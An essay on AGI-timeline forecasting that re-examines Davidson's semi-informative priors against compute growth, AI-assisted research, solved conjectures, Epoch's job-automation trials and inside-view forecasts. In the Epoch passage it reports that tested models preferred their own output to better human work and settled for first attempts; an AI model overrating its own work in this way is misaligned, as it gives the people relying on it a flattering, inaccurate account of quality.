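The lifetime anchor gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses as much computation as a human brain performs in thirty years, roughly 10^24 operations. The evolutionary anchor puts the 50% point at 10^41 operations, the estimated computation of all nervous systems in the history of evolution. The evolutionary anchor gives the higher forecast, which seems odd because it requires so much more computation.

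The reason is the start-time. The evolutionary anchor rules out AGI below 10^21 operations, about two weeks of a brain's activity, so failures before that point don't count. The 50% point is twenty factors of ten higher. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of them, and the cheaper run in 2036 would cover another 3.3, so the chance is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. The lifetime anchor starts in 1956 and counts failures over nearly eighteen factors of ten. The log-uniform rule, which spreads probability evenly over orders of magnitude, also starts late. Much of the rise from 10% to 15% therefore comes from discarding old failures, and someone who thinks those failures are informative should not accept it.

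### How the forecasts have held up

Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which would have brought the largest runs to around 10^27 operations by 2026. A commenter on the essay *My picture of the present in AI* thought it plausible that Anthropic's Mythos was large enough to make use of that many.

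Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such estimates have typically been too high, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on LessWrong, notes that the largest models may have used more, and this definition of a trial depends on the largest run.

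Even a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which is large by 2021 standards, would use 333 times GPT-3's total compute. That amounts to about 32 trials in six years, or 5.3 a year, which is slightly more than the five a year required in the $100 billion scenario and twice the rate in the $100 million scenario. A run of 10^27 FLOP would amount to about 44 trials, more than the total through 2036 in the $100 million scenario.

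Spending has also exceeded the cautious forecast. If prices have fallen as Davidson expected, a run of 10^26 operations costs around $270 million. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million for the whole of 2023. A billion-dollar run therefore looks easy to afford, although the $10 billion wasn't the price of a single run. The record for computing capacity at one site has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Training runs that grew at the same rate would add 6.5 trials a year.

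The idea that larger runs drive progress has held up less well. Kaplan writes that recent gains in capability have come mostly from better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, likewise thinks compute is a poorer guide to how fast the frontier advances than outsiders expected, as IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts many models on a single scale of capability and estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If research still grows by 11% a year, one doubling of research is now worth about seventeen doublings of compute, rather than five. At that exchange rate, a trial is roughly one doubling of compute, and the forecasts for 2036 fall from 7% and 13% to about 3% and 5%. Faster algorithmic progress therefore lowers the forecast chance of AGI, which is perverse.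 The calculation credits researchers with all of the improvement, though their experiments need compute as well, but I think the result is still a good reason not to read much into the compute-based numbers.

### Growth adds failures as well as chances

Suppose there have been x trials a year since 1956 and the same rate continues. The chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020, is

16x/(299 + 80x).

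One trial a year gives a probability of 4.2%, ten give 14.6%, and a hundred give 19.3%. However fast research grows, if the rate is steady, the probability never passes the 20% that Laplace's rule gave, because faster growth adds failed trials in the past as well as chances in the future. It can exceed 20% only if growth speeds up after 2020 or the start-time is later.

Some of the expected trials have also failed since 2020. If 2026 ends without AGI and the largest run is 10^26 operations, 32 of them will have failed. The $100 million scenario would then have ten trials left before the end of 2036, giving a 1.8% chance of AGI by then, and the $100 billion scenario would have 48, giving an 8% chance.

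The number of trials depends on how fast inputs are growing, so the hazard falls when growth slows, even if inputs are at record levels. There is some reason to expect compute growth to slow. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Their compute can grow faster than the world total for a while as they take a larger share of it. Within a few years they may be using most of it, and their growth would then depend on how quickly the industry can build more.

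In the compute version of the model, such a slowdown concentrates the chance of AGI in this decade. Suppose the current 5.3 trials a year continue through 2030, and then spending stops rising while the price of computation halves every two and a half years, which gives 1.5 trials a year. Starting from 10^26 operations at the end of 2026, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 3.7%. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance over the following decade is only 2.6%. Someone who thinks large computers create opportunities merely by being large will find this drop unconvincing, since the computers of the 2030s would still be the largest ever built.

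A plateau in the number of researchers has a larger effect, because each further 1% of cumulative research takes longer than the last. In Davidson's example, the field grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stops growing, and the chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is 41%. With calendar-year trials and the same starting probability, that chance is about 1 in 4,000.

### When AI does some of the research

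All of this assumes that people do the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. OpenAI reported the same month that, when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March.

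Adding those hours directly to the count of researcher-years would be a mistake. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour and experiments also need compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a related criticism of METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more computers for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The calculation uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%.

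Davidson suggested, as future work, defining a trial as a 1% rise in a mixture of labour and compute. This looks like the right fix, but it would require measuring how much labour AI contributes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute.

Even with good measurements, a one-time boost from AI would not raise the hazard for long. If AI doubled the effective research workforce in 2027, there would be about 4.7 trials that year instead of 2.5, and the chance of AGI would rise from 0.5% to 1%. Once the workforce went back to growing at 11% a year, the number of trials would gradually return to 2.5 a year. If AI instead doubled the total amount of research every year, there would be 16 trials a year, and the chance of AGI in the first year would be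 about 3.4%.

A deeper problem is that AI labour is not really separate from what is being forecast. Software that can replace any AI researcher at no greater cost already meets a good part of Davidson's definition of AGI. His isolated forecaster is allowed to know the size of the research effort but not what AI can do, and a report that AI did half of this year's research would reveal both. I don't see how to count such work as research effort without using the inside view.

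### Mathematical conjectures as a test

AI Impacts found a yearly rate of 1/170 for mathematical conjectures, which implies a median wait of about 118 years. This rate is a rough check on whether hazards stay constant when the inputs change. Davidson used it to estimate a 6% chance of AGI by 2036.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how hard certain logic problems are for computers. In November, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture was disproved, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved with AI's help.

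None of these is surprising alone. At 1/170 a year, a conjecture as old as the Riemann hypothesis had a 37% chance of lasting until 2026. But at that rate, we would need about 850 open conjectures to expect five solutions in one year, and there are surely far fewer that are as famous as these. I picked these five because AI solved them, so the comparison isn't a clean statistical test. Still, the old rate per calendar year looks badly out of date, and a sharp rise in the number of attempts is an obvious explanation. We can't tell from these results whether the chance per attempt also rose.

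The analogy with AGI is loose. A conjecture is stated exactly, and a computer can often check a proposed proof, so a machine can make many attempts and discard the bad ones with little compute. AGI has no comparable test that a system could run on each attempt, and building AGI may require large experiments. The old rate may still be a reasonable guide to what people achieved without AI between 1956 and 2020. Raising it because of the 2026 results would mean using evidence about what AI can now do, which the outside view was supposed to exclude.

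## Does the hazard change as the work progresses?

Even if the same hundred researchers had worked on AGI every year since 1956, using the same computers, the hazard could have changed. If AGI depends on several discoveries, nobody could have built it in the first year. By the fortieth year, researchers might have made most of the discoveries, and one more good idea might be enough. Counting trials by research effort or compute doesn't solve this problem, because under the prior the first trial still has a higher expected chance of success than any later one.

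The commenter who called Davidson's framework useless argued that, for any particular invention, the earliest attempts had almost no chance, and later ones had little more until people understood the prerequisites. After that, success was nearly inevitable. Another reader cited Thomas Edison in reply, who tried thousands of plant materials as light bulb filaments. Carbonised cotton thread worked, and it would have worked if he had tried it much earlier, so each test was like a lottery ticket. The commenter replied that Edison's tests came near the end of a long history. Humphry Davy had made a short-lived electric light early in the nineteenth century, and inventors had produced dozens of designs before Edison's. Thousands of people in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without making a bulb.

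A constant hazard rate may suit a few years of testing filaments but not the whole history of electric lighting. Nobody knows whether AI research since 1956 is more like the filament tests or the longer history.

Davidson's simplest remedy is to start counting failures later. Someone who thinks AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its first ten years can start in 1966. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, this raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%. But Davidson admits that the hazard would not have jumped from zero in 1966, so he also builds models in which it rises gradually.

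### AGI in several parts

In the conjunctive model, AGI consists of several independent parts, and researchers must finish all of them. The parts could be abilities, such as driving, teaching and consulting, or breakthroughs, such as good memory and good planning. They can come in any order. Each part has its own prior, of the kind that Davidson otherwise uses for AGI as a whole. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/γ for each part, the chance of finishing all k parts within N years is

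(N/(γ − 1 + N))^k.

Adding parts makes AGI harder unless each part becomes easier. Davidson wants to see how the parts affect the timing alone, so he keeps the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, which is what 1/300 gives for a single part. Two parts then need a first-trial probability of about 1/100 each, because (100/199)² is about 25%. A hundred parts need about 42% each. The formula gives these chances of AGI in a single year, if it has not arrived before:

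| Year of research | One part | Two parts | 100 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1957) | 0.33% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 10th (1966) | 0.32% | 0.15% | Almost zero |
| 35th (1991) | 0.30% | 0.31% | 0.22% |
| 70th (2026) | 0.27% | 0.35% | 0.45% |
| 200th (2156) | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.35% |

With more than one part, the hazard starts near zero, rises for decades and then slowly falls. It rises because researchers probably finish more parts over time, which leaves less to do. It falls later because a long run of failures suggests whatever remains is hard. With two parts, the peak comes after about 70 years.

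The forecast for 2036 changes much less. Given no AGI by the end of 2020, it is 4.2% with one part, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100. Needing more parts may sound like a reason for pessimism, but it raises this forecast because the chance for the first century is still 25%, and more of that chance now falls in the later decades.

The change is small because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts remain. In the two-part case, each part had a 39% chance of being complete by the end of 2020. Given that at least one was unfinished, the chance that only one remained is 56%, and the chance that both did is 44%. The chance of finishing by 2036 is 8.9% if one part remained and 0.8% if both did, which gives a weighted average of 5.4%.

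Knowing which case is true therefore matters much more than switching models. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's rule, applied to parts that researchers have failed to finish since 1956:

| Parts known to be unfinished in 2020 | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2120 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 61% |
| Two | 4% | 37% |
| Three | 0.8% | 22% |

These numbers do not depend on how many parts there were at the start. If AGI had 1,000 parts and researchers had finished 997 of them, the chance of finishing the last three by 2036 would still be 0.8%. That is hard to believe, because 997 successes would be good reason to expect the last three to be manageable. The model excludes this inference because it treats the parts as independent. Davidson calls this assumption fairly unrealistic, though he notes that it only has to hold roughly, and for only two of the parts.

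He also tried a sequential model, in which researchers must complete the steps in a fixed order and can finish at most one a year. It has no convenient formula, so he simulated it. The hazard stays low for longer and then rises further. With ten steps, the annual chance overtakes that of the one-part model after about 50 years, and from then on the two differ by at most a factor of about two. Again, this is because the forecaster knows only that the last step is unfinished, and all the earlier steps may already be complete.

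Someone who thinks AGI takes many steps could reasonably reject the 25%. The 100-part forecast of 6.9% assumes that each part is easy enough that researchers had a 98.6% chance of finishing it within a century. Someone who thinks AGI needs a hundred difficult parts should give a much lower forecast, and would have done so in 1956 too. Davidson says he already allowed for this when he chose a first-trial probability as low as 1/300.

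### End-points and long tails

The hazard eventually falls in all of these models. A forecaster who is confident that AGI will arrive by some known point needs a model in which the hazard keeps rising as that point approaches.

Davidson's log-uniform model has such an end-point, measured in compute. It covers the same range as the evolutionary anchor, from 10^21 to 10^41 operations, and gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving within it. The other 20% covers the possibility that AGI needs more. The 80% is spread evenly over the 20 orders of magnitude in between, so each tenfold increase has a 4% chance when seen from the start. After k of them have failed, the chance for the next one is

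4/(100 − 4k).

If a prior gives each order of magnitude of computation a 4% chance of being the one at which AGI arrives, then at 10^26 operations, after five have failed, the chance for the next one is 4/80, or 5%. At 10^36, after fifteen have failed, it is 4/40, or 10%. The chance rises because each failure leaves fewer orders of magnitude at which AGI could arrive, just as a lost key becomes more likely to be in the next drawer after each empty one.

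This is why the model's forecasts for 2036 are high, at 15% with a $100 million training run and 29% with a $100 billion one. If the largest run by the end of 2026 uses 10^26 operations and has not produced AGI, the forecasts for the same spending fall to about 4% and 19%, because much of the expected growth has already happened.

These numbers are only as reliable as the end-point. The usual semi-informative prior can't make use of an end-point because its tail is too long. Suppose a forecaster rules out AGI below 10^20 operations and is 90% sure of it by 10^40. If the prior has one virtual success and treats each tenfold increase in operations as a trial, it has to put more than half of its probability below 10^23 to leave only 10% above 10^40. The forecaster's belief about 10^40 then implies a confident forecast of AGI below 10^23 that the forecaster didn't intend.

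A Pareto distribution has no end-point, and its hazard falls from the beginning. If nothing has happened by time T, the chance that it still hasn't happened by a later time t is (T/t)^α, and the hazard is α/t. With α = 1, this is the formula Sevilla and Erdil derived by removing the time unit from Laplace's rule. The hazard is then 1/64 per year after 64 years and 1/128 per year after 128 years. Success in the next 20 years after 20 years of failure is as likely as success in the next 30 years after 30 years of failure.

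That also makes the chance in the second year, after one failure, equal to the chance over the next 30 years after 30 failures. Davidson rejects this, as he rejects Laplace's rule, for being too optimistic about the first years. His own priors approach a Pareto distribution only once the failures greatly outnumber the trials the forecaster expected to need, and 70 failed years are far too few for that when the first-trial probability is 1/300.

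In a 2013 working paper, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a Pareto distribution for when people will have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI needs, rather than for when AGI will arrive. They compared this event to an aeroplane starting to taxi to the runway, as opposed to taking off, according to *New Paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They concluded that a Pareto distribution calls for more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median, because it puts more of its probability soon after the present. After 64 years without the event, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 gives a 13.5% chance that it happens in the next ten years, compared with 10.3% for a constant known hazard with the same median wait.

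### Does the shape of the curve matter?

Davidson suspects that any other reasonable distribution would change his forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two. This assumes no change in how hard AGI looked before the work began, how strongly the forecaster reacts to failure, or how fast research inputs will grow. He calls the argument inconclusive and lists several distributions he had not tried.

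One of these is the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Fitting it to Davidson's 25% chance of AGI in the first century and his median of 299 years gives a 4.5% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with his 4.2%. A more aggressive alternative keeps the 25% for the century but has the chance of AGI arriving in a given year grow in proportion to the years since 1956, which gives 6.4%. Both results are well within a factor of two of Davidson's.

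The 25% doesn't determine the forecast by itself, because someone could place all of it between 2021 and 2036 and get a forecast of 25%. Davidson excludes such curves because a deeply uncertain person in 1956 had no reason to single out those sixteen years. This is fair for his isolated forecaster, but many people in 2026 think they have a reason to single out the next ten years.

The choice of a century also matters. If the first-trial probability is 1/1000, the one-part model gives 1.5% for 2036. With 100 parts and the same chance of AGI in the first 500 years, instead of the first 100, the forecast drops to about 0.1%. Davidson mentions this possibility but thinks it unreasonable to be confident in it, because it leaves almost no chance of AGI within a century of effort. His reference classes do count against such a low chance, but they are loose analogies, and it isn't obvious that they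 are better evidence about the first 100 years than about the first 500.

Finally, the factor of two depends on the forecaster not knowing what work remains. In the two-part example, learning that neither part was finished would cut the forecast nearly sevenfold. The factor of two seems about right for someone who knows only that AGI does not exist, but it is little help in judging how far the forecast should move once that person looks at an AI system.

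### Looking at actual AI systems

Davidson says that his framework stops being useful when the evidence it excludes is reliable and informative enough. For example, nobody needs a prior to forecast the next iPhone's release date if Apple has announced it, or to forecast the number of transistors on a chip, which has grown at a fairly steady rate that people can measure and extrapolate. The framework's usefulness for AGI therefore depends on whether anyone can measure the remaining work nearly as well.

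Epoch AI has tried to measure part of it by giving models its own staff's work. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the verdict was "not yet" (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65%. It argues that ordinary benchmarks overstate what AI can do at work, because they favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train for the benchmarks.

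Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

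So AGI in Davidson's sense had not arrived. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, but Mollick's definition only requires matching most experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and it leaves out most actual jobs.

Putting Epoch's findings straight into the conjunctive model can badly mislead a forecaster, because the model ignores how fast people are finishing the unfinished parts. If having original ideas and judging one's own work are two independent parts, both still unfinished at the end of 2026, Laplace's rule gives a 1.5% chance of AGI by 2036. That calculation counts 70 years of failure against each part and takes no account of recent improvement, yet Fable's average rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November tests (if the grading was equally strict). The parts are also unlikely to be independent, because developers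 keep improving the same general-purpose models at many tasks at once.

### What other forecasters expect

Inside-view forecasters try to estimate that speed. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the simplest version, AI currently doubles the speed of coding, the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. That is 21 months from August 2026, which points to May 2028.

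After weighing other methods, Kokotajlo gives a median of November 2027, Halstead January 2029 and Lifland January 2030. All three assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates are for an Automated Coder, which is well short of AGI, so they are not directly comparable with Davidson's.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of AGI for the research organisation RAND. Prediction markets and models based on compute give central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey of experts, from 2023, gives a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the median in a 2022 survey. The 2023 survey's median for the full automation of labour is 2116. The time needed for deployment could explain part of this 69-year gap, but its size suggests that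 the answers also depend a lot on the wording of the question. The estimates in the 2030s and the 2047 median are all far earlier than Davidson's median, which falls after 2100.

The estimates have moved earlier under several methods, which Sarma and colleagues treat as a real signal. They also call the field immature, because no AGI forecasts have resolved and so nobody's calibration can be checked. Even people who share a model disagree widely. Lifland's own forecast is also wide, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it comes after October 2070. By Fallenstein and Mennen's test, AI has arguably not started taxiing.

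### How much should the prior count?

One critic complained in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy expected AGI to take two or three times as long as the typical AI safety researcher did. The critic suspected that funders were giving far too much weight to Davidson's report, even though priors of this kind had failed to predict that AI would reach the level of the Turing test.

This argument has some merit. With calendar-year trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, a goal that researchers had pursued without success since 1956 had only a 1.4% chance of being achieved between 2021 and 2025. If it was achieved, the weight on a rule that had given it a 10% chance should rise about sevenfold relative to the weight on the first rule. But one surprising success, picked out after the fact, is a poor test of a method that makes predictions about many goals. The Turing test is also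 easier than AGI and should have had a higher first-trial probability. Davidson concedes that his way of choosing inputs may be too crude to reflect minor differences between goals, so the inputs may be more at fault than the framework.

A participant in the same discussion defended longer forecasts by arguing that safety researchers might share the same mistake, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field and they learn from one another. The same worry applies to forecasting models. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that three methods, based on the length of coding tasks, the speed-up in coding and company revenue, gave similar dates. But the same three people built the model and chose its inputs, so an error in their picture of AI progress could affect all three results. A forecast from the history of other technologies would not contain that error.

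Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people outside the field have their own reasons to favour long timelines, such as not wanting to sound like a crackpot, and thought it better to argue about the evidence than to guess whose bias is stronger. The outside view also depends on personal judgement, since Davidson chose the reference classes and weighted them by intuition.

The prior is useful as a starting point for the other evidence, which is how Davidson meant it. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year rule gives a 2.6% chance of AGI by 2036. Suppose that current systems convince a forecaster that AGI will come by 2066 but provide no more information about the date. The rule gives a 9.8% chance of AGI by 2066, and 2.6% is about 27% of that, so the forecast for 2036 rises to 27%. The prior still spreads the probability over four decades, which keeps the forecaster from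 assuming that AGI is close just because it no longer seems centuries away.

The prior can also be a fallback. Suppose a forecaster's inside-view models give a 60% chance of AGI by 2036, but the forecaster thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a shared mistake makes them worthless. Using the prior's 2.6% in that case gives 41% overall. To get down to 8%, the forecaster would have to be about 90% sure that the models were worthless. The models' lack of a track record justifies a lot of doubt, but probably not that much.
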